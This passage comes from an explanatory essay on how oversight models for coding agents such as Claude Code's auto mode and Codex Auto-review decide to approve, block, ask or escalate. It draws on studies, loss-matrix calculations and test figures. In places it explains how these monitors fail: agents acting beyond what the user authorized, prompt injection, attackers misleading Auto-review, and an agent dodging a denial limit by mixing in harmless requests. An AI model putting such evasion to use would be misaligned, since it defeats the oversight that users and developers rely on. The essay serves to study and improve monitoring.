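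The study has several limitations as evidence about escalation. Anthropic tested its own product and published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a careless approval put none of their own work at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier would each have stopped, and a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous one. The dangerous command also arrived among routine prompts. An overseer that decides 96% of cases itself would send a person only the few it found doubtful, and people may look harder at those. The 13.6% therefore applies to software that asks about nearly everything, and it may be too low for an overseer that asks rarely.

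Anthropic's evidence from real projects points in the same direction but is weaker. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026, all already flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found harm as serious as damage to a production system in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

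### Prompts that give the reviewer little to judge

Tiredness is only part of the explanation, because many prompts give even an alert reviewer too little information to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command and not its effect on the files. For instance, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

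In the branch deletion example from the first section, the user would learn very little from seeing a command with a pattern in it. The user could answer "Delete 14 branches on the shared server, 9 of them created by other people?", but to ask that, the overseer or the surrounding software must first work out what the command would do.

Developers may also supervise agents in ways that approval rates don't capture. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers' habits, hypothesizes that people who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. It also suggests having agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, and provide checkpoints so that developers can undo mistakes they missed. Nobody has yet shown that either measure improves approval decisions, and the study leaves that question to future work.

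### What to tell the person

An overseer that escalates has to tell the reviewer something about why. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of that message. The study recruited 198 participants online to decide whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each version. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right on exactly half. The participants did not know that the model had deferred on every photograph.

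With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. A note that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%. Showing the model's prediction instead lowered accuracy to about 56%, and showing both gave about 59% (these two figures follow from averages in the paper). The benefit of the note and the harm from the prediction were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suspect the note made people concentrate harder.

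The predictions did harm because the model tended to be wrong on the same photographs that participants found difficult. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, and seeing its prediction added only 5.1 points to their accuracy. On the photographs it got wrong, people were close to guessing, and many followed the prediction. Their accuracy there was 41.9% with the prediction alone and 50.6% on average with the other versions.

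This result suggests that an overseer should tell the reviewer that it could not settle the case, but not which way it leans. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result will hold for other tasks or for experts. They also didn't test messages that contain facts, such as who created a branch, and those seem much more useful than a guess. It is harder to decide whether to include the agent's own explanation. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a review request include the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the run. That reasoning may help the reviewer decide quickly, but it comes from the system under review and will usually favour approval.

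#### Later experiments

A larger study with professionals found that a deferral message can cause errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination, and each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a model's help. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the words "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or withheld.

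| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues think that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although all the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may explain some of the difference. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

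The same misreading could easily occur with an agent's actions. Suppose a script contains five commands, and the overseer objects to one and defers on another. A reviewer may assume the objection is the overseer's only concern and overlook the deferred command, which nobody has judged.

Deferring also affects how people treat the overseer's other advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. An AI adviser either advised on all eight or told participants it would advise selectively and then withheld advice on two, chosen at random. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. There, people who rated themselves highly on finance switched to the adviser's recommendation 53% of the time if it had withheld advice earlier and 38% if it had not. Among the other participants,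 the acceptance rates were 68% if it had withheld advice and 73% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so greater acceptance was an improvement, but if an overseer makes mistakes, people would also accept more of those.

A human reviewer may not know the answer either. People with access to AI advice become less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). A prompt with only "approve" and "deny" gives reviewers no way to say they don't know. A third button that sends the case to someone better informed would at least keep them from having to guess.

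### Limited time and harder cases

Escalating only a few cases saves a lot of work, but those cases are unusually hard for both the model and people. Bondi and colleagues set their model to defer on 1% of images and estimate that this would cut a month's human review from 302 hours to about 3. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred. Individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of the project's images correctly, but participants in the experiment correctly labelled only 58.4% of the deferred ones when shown no message. The participants were different people and the images were a specially selected sample, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor predictor of their accuracy on escalated ones.

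Reviewers' hours limit how much an overseer can escalate. If the hypothetical batch from the first section were ten times larger, agents would propose 10,000 actions in a day and the overseer would escalate 400, of which 80 are harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case gets through 240 in eight hours. If cases come in random order and the reviewer catches 75% of the harmful ones, the reviewer sees 48 harmful actions and lets 12 run. The other 160 cases, 32 of them harmful, time out. If the default is "proceed", those 32 also run, for a total of 44. If the default is "stop", only the 12 run, but the timeout also stops 128 legitimate actions. An unanswered escalation is in effect an abstention, so the default still matters, and a designer who assumed otherwise may have chosen it carelessly.

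Delays become long well before the reviewer is busy all the time. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and review times vary at random, a case takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours from arrival to answer. μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive. At two minutes per case, μ is 30. With 24 arrivals an hour, the average is 10 minutes, and with 29 it is an hour. A user whose agent has to wait an hour for permission has a good reason to switch the checks off.

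AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers to keep the queue for human review short. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run while the operator gets a notice, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. An automated check removes clear policy violations before a person sees them. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies. AWS also advises operators to monitor the queue's length. Research protocols that use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a capable one also ration human review.

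The overseer's choice of which cases to escalate changes the mix of cases people see as well as their difficulty. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral rules on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the rules deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. In a separate experiment, 226 people each classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. Their average accuracy was 75% with an even mix and 65–66% when nine in ten images were of one type.

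People made more mistakes on whichever type dominated. They recognized 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix, 62% when nearly all were smooth and 79% when few were. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In support, they found that people in the uneven groups were more often wrong when they switched answers after a longer run.

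If reviewers of agents behaved like the galaxy participants, they would block too many actions when most of the queue was harmless. Anthropic's testers instead approved nearly everything, which is closer to earlier findings that airport screeners miss rare dangerous objects. Differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. The galaxy participants gained nothing by choosing one answer over the other, whereas approving a command lets the work continue. The Anthropic testers also met only one dangerous command in a whole session. It is therefore hard to predict whether reviewers will block too much or approve too much, and a catch rate measured on an even mix of test cases may not apply to the queue an overseer produces.

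### Escalating to a stronger model

A stronger model can also serve as the next decider. It costs less than a person's time, and there is no reason to expect it to tire after 50 prompts. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one. Let s₁ be the probability that the small model's answer is right, s₂ the same for the larger model, c the cost of escalating and W the cost of a wrong answer. Keeping the task has an expected cost of (1 − s₁)W, and escalating it costs c + (1 − s₂)W. The small model should therefore escalate if

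s₁ < s₂ − c/W

Shaikh also lets the small model hand over partway through its answer. If n steps remain and each uses an amount k of computation, escalating saves nk and so adds nk/W to the right-hand side. The small model should therefore escalate somewhat more readily near the start of an answer. In a first test with two code-writing models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, handing over partway gave better results at the same cost than deciding after a complete answer.

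The rule assumes that the larger model is equally reliable on every case, and the evidence on harder cases makes that doubtful. Suppose that c is 2, W is 100 and the larger model is right 95% of the time overall. The threshold is then 93%, so an overseer that is 85% sure of its verdict escalates. But if the larger model is right on only 80% of the cases that reach it, the threshold should be 78%. Escalating then produces an average loss of 22, compared with 15 for keeping the case. s₂ therefore has to be estimated from escalated cases. A designer would also need separate penalties for false approvals and false blocks, but Shaikh's rule has only one W.

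Shaikh identifies confident mistakes as the main way such a system fails. If the first model gives a wrong verdict with 99% confidence, it never escalates, so the quality of the second model makes no difference. The same is true when the system escalates to a person instead of a second model.

Some cases need a person no matter how good the models become. The branch deletion is one of them if the conversation doesn't make clear what the user meant.

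## Asking for more information before deciding

An overseer can request more information and then decide, rather than escalate the decision to someone else. Waiting for the answer is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to change the verdict. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much knowing the answer is expected to improve the outcome of the decision. The overseer should ask only if this value outweighs the drawbacks of asking, including the delay.

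The method in Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, is to find the best action under present beliefs, find the best action after each possible answer, and compare the two. In terms of costs, the formula is

value of a question = C(now) − Σ P(answer) × C(after that answer)

where C is the expected cost of the best available verdict.

### One check that matters and one that doesn't

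Suppose an agent tries to push (upload) a file of unreleased sales figures to a code repository that may be public. The overseer assigns a 90% probability that the repository is private. As in the earlier examples, a false approval has a loss of 100 and a false block has a loss of 4. The probabilities of harm are invented.

| | Probability of harm | Cost of approving | Cost of blocking | Best verdict |
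|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 6.45% | 6.45 | 3.74 | block |
| Repository is private | 0.5% | 0.50 | 3.98 | approve |
| Repository is public | 60% | 60.00 | 1.60 | block |

Without the check, the overseer blocks the action, with an expected loss of 3.74. With the check, it approves instead nine times out of ten, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.60 = 0.61. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by 3.13, far more than querying the server adds.

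Suppose the file also contains the password to a customer database. The probability of harm is 30% if the repository is private, since many employees could still read the password, and 95% if it is public. Without the check, the probability is 36.5% and blocking has an expected loss of 2.54. The overseer should block whether the answer is "private", with an expected loss of 2.80, or "public", with an expected loss of 0.20. The average is still 2.54, so the check doesn't reduce the expected loss, even though the answer would change the probability of harm a great deal. For an overseer that can only approve or block, a question has value only if at least one answer would move that probability across the 3.85% threshold.

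Some systems instead ask the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In both examples, the check removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the repository's visibility, so this measure gives it the same score. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared the two approaches in an assistant that asks users what they meant. The assistant completed more tasks successfully, with fewer questions, when it chose questions by value minus cost.

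An overseer that looks only one question ahead can also miss useful questions. Suppose a push is harmless only if the repository is private and the file contains no secrets, and each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding. The overseer starts at a 75% probability of harm. One good answer lowers this to 50%, but the overseer still blocks the push, so neither question is useful alone. Asking both reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0. A designer who knows that certain facts matter only in combination should have the overseer request them together.

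Dong and colleagues' method looks one question ahead and uses a language model's own probability estimates. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, against agents that asked a fixed number of questions or asked until they reached a confidence threshold. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a medical diagnosis worth 10 points, it kept asking for several rounds after the confidence-threshold agent had stopped, because even moderately informative questions were worth asking.

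The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In one set of games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. The model probably overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals, and a badly calibrated overseer could ask too many questions for the same reason.

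### Wald's sequential test

Often one check isn't decisive, and the overseer could run another. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gave the classical rule for deciding when to stop. Applied here, the overseer calculates a likelihood ratio after each check by dividing the probability of the evidence so far if the action is harmful by its probability if the action is harmless. The overseer concludes that the action is harmful if the ratio is above an upper boundary, concludes that it is harmless if the ratio is below a lower boundary, and otherwise runs another check.

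The boundaries come from the error rates the designer will tolerate. If f is the acceptable share of harmless actions blocked and m the acceptable share of harmful actions missed, they are

upper boundary = (1 − m)/f

lower boundary = m/(1 − f)

With f = 5% and m = 1%, the upper boundary is 19.8 and the lower is about 1/95. Suppose each check raises an alarm for 60% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones. An alarm multiplies the ratio by 3, and an all-clear halves it. Three alarms in a row bring the ratio to 27, so the overseer blocks. It approves only after seven all-clears in a row, which bring the ratio to 1/128. Approval requires more evidence because the designer tolerates fewer misses than false blocks.

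However long the test runs, it blocks at most f/(1 − m) of harmless actions, here 5.05%, and approves at most m/(1 − f) of harmful ones, here 1.05%. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. These guarantees cover error rates, not the probability that a particular blocked action is harmful. If 2% of actions are harmful, as in the batch of 1,000 in the first section, an action that raises three alarms in a row is about 36% likely to be harmful. To minimize expected loss, a designer has to combine the likelihood ratio with that base rate and the loss matrix.

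Wald's calculation also needs two fixed hypotheses and known probabilities for each new observation. Repeated answers from one language model tend to break the second requirement. In *CATWAY* the model's ten answers were usually unanimous, so ten votes may contain little more evidence than one, and treating them as independent would push the ratio past a boundary far too soon. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that breaks the first requirement. It samples a model's answers and tests whether the most common one is dominant. If the leading answer changes during sampling, the hypotheses change too, and Wald's error guarantee no longer holds.

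Different models may supply more independent evidence. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) extends the sequential approach to yes-or-no questions put to several language models, using a policy that can switch models as evidence accumulates. The paper proves this policy is optimal in the limit, but that doesn't show how well it would do with the two or three checks an overseer usually has time for.

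### Missing facts and missing permission

More evidence about the world can't substitute for missing permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act on their own initiative, separates the two in its mathematical model. One part represents the assistant's beliefs about the user's goals and surroundings, which any observation can change. The other is a ledger of permissions, which lists what the assistant may do, to which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event in which the user grants, changes or withdraws consent can alter the ledger. If a user has accepted ten deletions, the assistant can reasonably believe that they would accept an eleventh, but that belief doesn't change the ledger.

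In this model, an assistant without permission may ask for it but may not act, however large the expected benefit. With a loss matrix, by contrast, a high enough probability that the user would agree justifies approval. Requiring permission protects the user from an overconfident overseer, but it would produce many questions because people rarely spell out every step of a task. A reasonable compromise is to infer permission for actions that are easy to undo and require explicit permission for the rest.

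Codex has something close to a ledger entry. According to OpenAI, a user can select a recently denied action and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The overseer still reviews the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Before approving the branch deletion from the first section, the overseer needs both a fact and a permission. A command can check in a second whether the main code already contains the work on each branch, but only the user can give permission to delete the server's branches. If the overseer has a single "ask" verdict, the surrounding software has to work out which of the two is missing. If the software sends every "ask" to the user, people get questions that a command could have answered, and the extra prompts can tire them. If it lets a tool or another model reply, it may treat evidence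 that the deletion would do little damage as permission to delete.

Using a single verdict for missing facts and missing permission also makes the logs less useful. A designer who sees that the overseer asks on 10% of actions can't tell whether to add an automatic check or get clearer instructions from users at the start. Two verdicts would fix this, one naming the missing fact and the other naming the missing permission and who can grant it. If both are missing, the overseer should usually get the fact first, because the user needs to know what they are agreeing to.

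### Where the answer comes from

| Source | What it can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user | permission, and what a request meant | slow, and may approve without reading |
| A read-only check | the current state of files, branches or servers | can't grant permission |
| A second look by the overseer | a more careful reading of the same material | adds no new facts |
| The agent's own account | a pointer to evidence that the overseer can check | likely to favour approval whether or not the action is safe |

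Read-only checks use few resources and don't need a person's attention. Anthropic has added two to Claude Code. Before a push, the overseer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks which changes the command would affect. Anthropic added these checks after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The overseer's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the overseer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to the extra context, but it changed the rules on sharing data at the same time, so the effect of the checks alone is unknown.

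If nobody checks whether a repository is public, the overseer has to rely on an assumption. Anthropic has it assume that the repository is private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or an earlier check in the conversation showed that it is public. This is cautious when the agent wants to copy code out of the repository, because private code shouldn't become public, but not when it wants to push confidential figures into it. In the example above, assuming "private" would lead the overseer to approve, at an expected cost of 6.45, instead of blocking, at 3.74.

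An overseer that reads files and web pages may also read instructions that an attacker planted there, so Claude Code hides the output of the agent's tools from its overseer. According to Anthropic, the overseer rarely needs this output, though without it the overseer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number of a job it wants to cancel or made the number up. Codex's overseer sees tool outputs and can run read-only checks, but rarely runs them. A check that returns a single value, such as "public", gives an attacker less opportunity to insert instructions than one that returns a page of text.

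#### The agent's own account

The overseer could ask the agent why an action is safe. The agent often has the most detailed knowledge of the task, but developers train it to complete tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Even an honest account can mislead, because an agent that has mistaken a shared branch for its own will report that the branch is its own. An agent that an attacker has hijacked will probably defend the action too.

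In Wald's terms, the agent's account has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose an agent describes 95% of its legitimate pushes and 80% of its harmful ones as safe. In the sales example, hearing "this is safe" would lower the probability of harm only from 6.45% to about 5.5%, so the overseer should still block. The visibility check would have changed that probability to 0.5% or 60%, depending on the result.

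Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the overseer worse at catching overeager actions, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic suspects that the shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the decision. When the overseer saw only the agent's commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly requested. The version in use therefore reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. An agent's explanation can still help the overseer find evidence. If the agent claims that the user approved a deletion earlier, the overseer can look for that message and judge it directly.

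### Claude Code's second look

Claude Code's overseer had two stages in the version that Anthropic measured. The first was a fast filter that answered with a single token and was told to block when in doubt. If it flagged an action, the same model reread the same material and reasoned step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

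| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (real traffic) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A "block" from the first stage sends the action to the second stage for another look, while an "allow" is final. The second stage can therefore turn a block into an approval but never the reverse, so adding it can only lower false blocks and raise misses. Judging by the figures, the second stage approved about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged, and about 11% of the overeager ones.

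That exchange is worthwhile only if harmful actions are rare enough. With penalties of 100 for a miss and 4 for a false block, and not counting the extra reasoning, the second look is worthwhile if fewer than about 3% of the actions it could review are harmful. With a penalty of 1,000 for a miss, the limit falls to about 0.3%. The 17% is also uncertain, since it corresponds to about nine of 52 actions and has a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

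In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the overseer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the overseer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the overseer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

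These mistakes are about permission. A second look at the same conversation can clear up a false alarm if the fast filter overlooked evidence of safety, but it can't find permission that the conversation doesn't contain. When the conversation is ambiguous, the overseer needs an answer from the user, and this overseer has no verdict that lets it ask for one.

Sending every disagreement between the stages to the user would be a poor remedy. It would interrupt people on about 8% of harmless actions, and if they caught dangerous commands at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, it would recover only about 1.4 of the 10 percentage points lost at the second stage. It seems better to ask the user only when the second stage judges the action dangerous and would approve it solely because of something the user said. The question could state the exact action.

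### Consulting someone without being bound by the answer

In ordinary learning to defer, a system that consults an expert must adopt the expert's answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Its system pays for an answer, corrects it and then makes its own prediction. The paper's example is a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. The raw forecasts may not be worth the fee, but they become useful once the system learns to subtract the error.

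The system chooses the correction before it sees the answer, and improves the correction as outcomes arrive. On weather data from Jena in Germany, its average cost including fees was 3.73, against 4.02 for the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. In a separate test, the system consulted an expert in 96% of cases, but in only 0.1% when the fee was fifty times higher. The system had the lowest cost at all six fees tested.

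An overseer should treat a reviewer's reply as evidence. Suppose an action has a 10% probability of harm, and the reviewer refuses 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of harmless ones (an assumed figure). Blocking the action has an expected loss of 3.6. Escalating has an expected loss of about 8.7 if the reviewer's answer is binding, even before counting the interruption, because the reviewer would approve most harmful actions. If the answer isn't binding, approval lowers the probability of harm only to 9%, so the overseer should block the action whatever the reviewer says and has no reason to ask. If the reviewer instead refuses 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, approval lowers the probability to 1.2%, which changes the verdict, and asking reduces the expected loss by about 2.4.

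The method is harder to apply to overseers than to weather because the system in the study learned the true outcome after every prediction, whereas nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have done harm. Correcting what users say also makes more sense for facts than for permission. An overseer may give less weight to a user's statement that a repository is private, but if the user refuses permission, it shouldn't infer that they probably meant yes.

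The information the overseer gives the expert also matters. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses both an expert and a source of information to buy for that expert. A source is worth buying if it is expected to reduce the expert's error by more than its fee, and the same source may help one expert and not another. For example, a list of who created each branch could help a user a great deal, while a stronger model might benefit more from the full conversation.

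### When to stop asking

A system that can always ask another question needs a rule for when to stop. The basic rule is to decide as soon as no remaining question would help enough to justify asking it. Dong and colleagues also set a maximum number of questions, a sensible precaution because their method overvalued questions in the games with a high penalty for asking. Wald's boundaries don't limit how long a single run can last, so a sequential test needs a maximum too.

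The loss matrix also limits how much questioning is worthwhile. If correct verdicts have zero loss, even perfect information can't save more than the current expected loss. In the sales example that is 3.74, so no plan of questions that adds an expected loss above 3.74 can be worthwhile. If each interruption of the user adds a loss of 1, a plan to ask four questions is already too long.

Repeated denials are a related problem, and existing coding agents limit them. Claude Code returns control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total, or ends the process if the run is unattended. OpenAI's Codex aborts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count, so an agent could avoid the first limit by mixing in harmless requests, but the second limit would still apply.

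A designer who adds a "request for information" verdict to a system that counts denials should give requests a separate counter. Otherwise each request could reset the count of denials, and an agent could alternate between requests and denials for a long time. The overseer should repeat a question only if there is new evidence, and it should stop asking about an action once permission is refused. When it reaches its limit on requests, it has to return a final verdict based on what it knows. If it still lacks permission for an irreversible action, it should block the action.

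## Blocking, explaining a refusal and approving with conditions

When the overseer blocks an action, the user may lose a few seconds or an afternoon's work, depending on what the software does next. The designer therefore has some control over B, the loss from a false block in the loss matrix. The designer also has some control over the harm an approved action can do, because the overseer can attach conditions to its approval.

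### Four forms of refusal

| Form | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | The agent stops, and its unfinished work waits for someone to restart it | OSGuard, after three rejected proposals for one step |
| Deny without a reason | The agent continues but knows only that the action didn't run | Claude Code, in most sessions |
| Deny with a reason | The agent continues and can look for a safer route | Codex |
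| Hard denial | The user can't lift the refusal by consenting to the action | Claude Code, for sending private data outside the user's environment |

A hard denial limits what the user can permit but doesn't limit what the agent can try next, so a designer can combine it with any of the other forms.

Ending the task after a block gives a hijacked agent no second attempt, but it also means that a false block ends a legitimate task. At the 0.4% false block rate in Anthropic's original tests, an agent that takes 250 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that about one in ten Claude Code sessions at the payroll software company Gusto includes a denial. Claude Code therefore lets the agent continue after a denial and look for a safer way to proceed.

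Giving a reason makes that search easier. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user wanted read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. If the overseer replies that the role allows far more than the user requested, the agent can choose a narrower one. After a refusal without a reason, the agent has to guess whether the problem was the role, the account or the whole task.

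Even so, Claude Code now usually doesn't tell its agent why an action was blocked. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the message in most sessions since version 2.1.208 is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the overseer in those sessions rates the severity of each action on a scale and doesn't write an explanation. Anthropic's documentation has no figures on whether agents recover less often as a result. Withholding the reason may improve safety, because an agent working against the user learns less about what the overseer objects to.

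#### Refusals that consent can't lift

Claude Code's overseer has a built-in hard denial for sending code or secrets out of the user's environment. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Most other dangerous actions, including the branch deletion from the first section, get a soft denial, which the user can lift by specifically asking for the action.

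Hard denials are useful because overseers are bad at judging consent, which explains most of the misses that Anthropic examined. A rule that ignores consent can't fail in that way. It also suits cases where the user has no right to consent, such as publishing an employer's customer data. But nobody can correct a false block from within auto mode. A user who leaves auto mode to run one command may not switch back, and the overseer then won't review any later commands. For this reason, designers should probably keep the list of hard denials short.

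A hard denial inside the overseer still depends on how a model interprets a rule written in prose. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate "deny" rule. Ordinary software checks each action against this rule before the overseer sees it, so neither the overseer nor the user's stated wishes can override the result. This matters most to organizations, because a developer's personal exceptions can override the organization's soft denials but not its administrators' deny rules.

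### Why a recoverable denial can be stricter

With L at 100, reducing B from 4 to 1 lowers the threshold for blocking, B/(L + B), from 3.8% to about 1%. The overseer then blocks more legitimate actions, but after most of these mistakes the agent only has to try once more and doesn't fail the whole task. When a mistaken denial does so little harm, there is also less reason to ask a person.

B is low only if a safer route exists and the agent finds it. If the user wants the old branches deleted from the server, no safer command will do that, and the agent has to stop and ask. A designer should therefore estimate B as the loss from a retry, plus the loss from a stalled task multiplied by how often the agent fails to recover. OpenAI has published some figures on recovery.

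### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. Previously, users could approve each action outside the sandbox themselves, write rules to exempt some of them, or choose "Full Access", which removes the restrictions. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent judges each request to leave the sandbox, based on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. Trębacz and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting as the overseer, and report that more powerful models did better in their tests.

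OpenAI's illustrative sample contains 10,000 actions from its internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions, so auto-review reduced interruptions 240-fold in this sample. OpenAI reports a reduction of roughly 200-fold for the deployment. Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials.

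The sample shows how often actions were interrupted, but it is weak evidence about safety because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the seven denied ones were harmless. The proportions also depend on the kind of work and on how the user set up the sandbox.

| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that Auto-review approved | 99.1% | Real Codex use at OpenAI |
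| Approval rate when actions inside the sandbox also count | 99.93% | Real Codex use at OpenAI |
| Overeager actions denied | 90.3% | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations |
| Prompt-injection attacks denied | 99.3% | Synthetic cases of running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data |
| Harmful runs with at least one denial | 96.1% | The hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench |

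The 99.93% mostly reflects the sandbox, since Auto-review never saw 93% of the actions in the sample. To measure usability, Trębacz and colleagues compared Auto-review's decisions with users' approvals from March 2026. If those users were always right, Auto-review blocks about 0.9% of legitimate requests. But users approve nearly everything, so some of Auto-review's denials may have been correct.

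The catch rates come from synthetic cases because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The 99.3% covers only three kinds of attack, and it falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review mostly allowed the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench figure comes from a more lenient test than the others, because one denial anywhere in a run counts as a success. If its errors were independent, an overseer that caught only half of harmful actions would still catch at least one in 97% of runs that contained five.

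An outside test was less favourable. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had Full Access and in 5.83% when it used Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools instead of either company's, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The result is therefore weak evidence about which product is safer now, but it suggests that a 99% catch rate on one set of synthetic attacks may not carry over to another.

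Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee. In tests by people and by AI systems, they found cases where attackers could mislead it into allowing commands without the user's approval. They also say it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it reviews only actions that leave the sandbox and judges them by what the agent submits. They recommend more monitoring, such as reading the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting.

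### Limits on repeated denials

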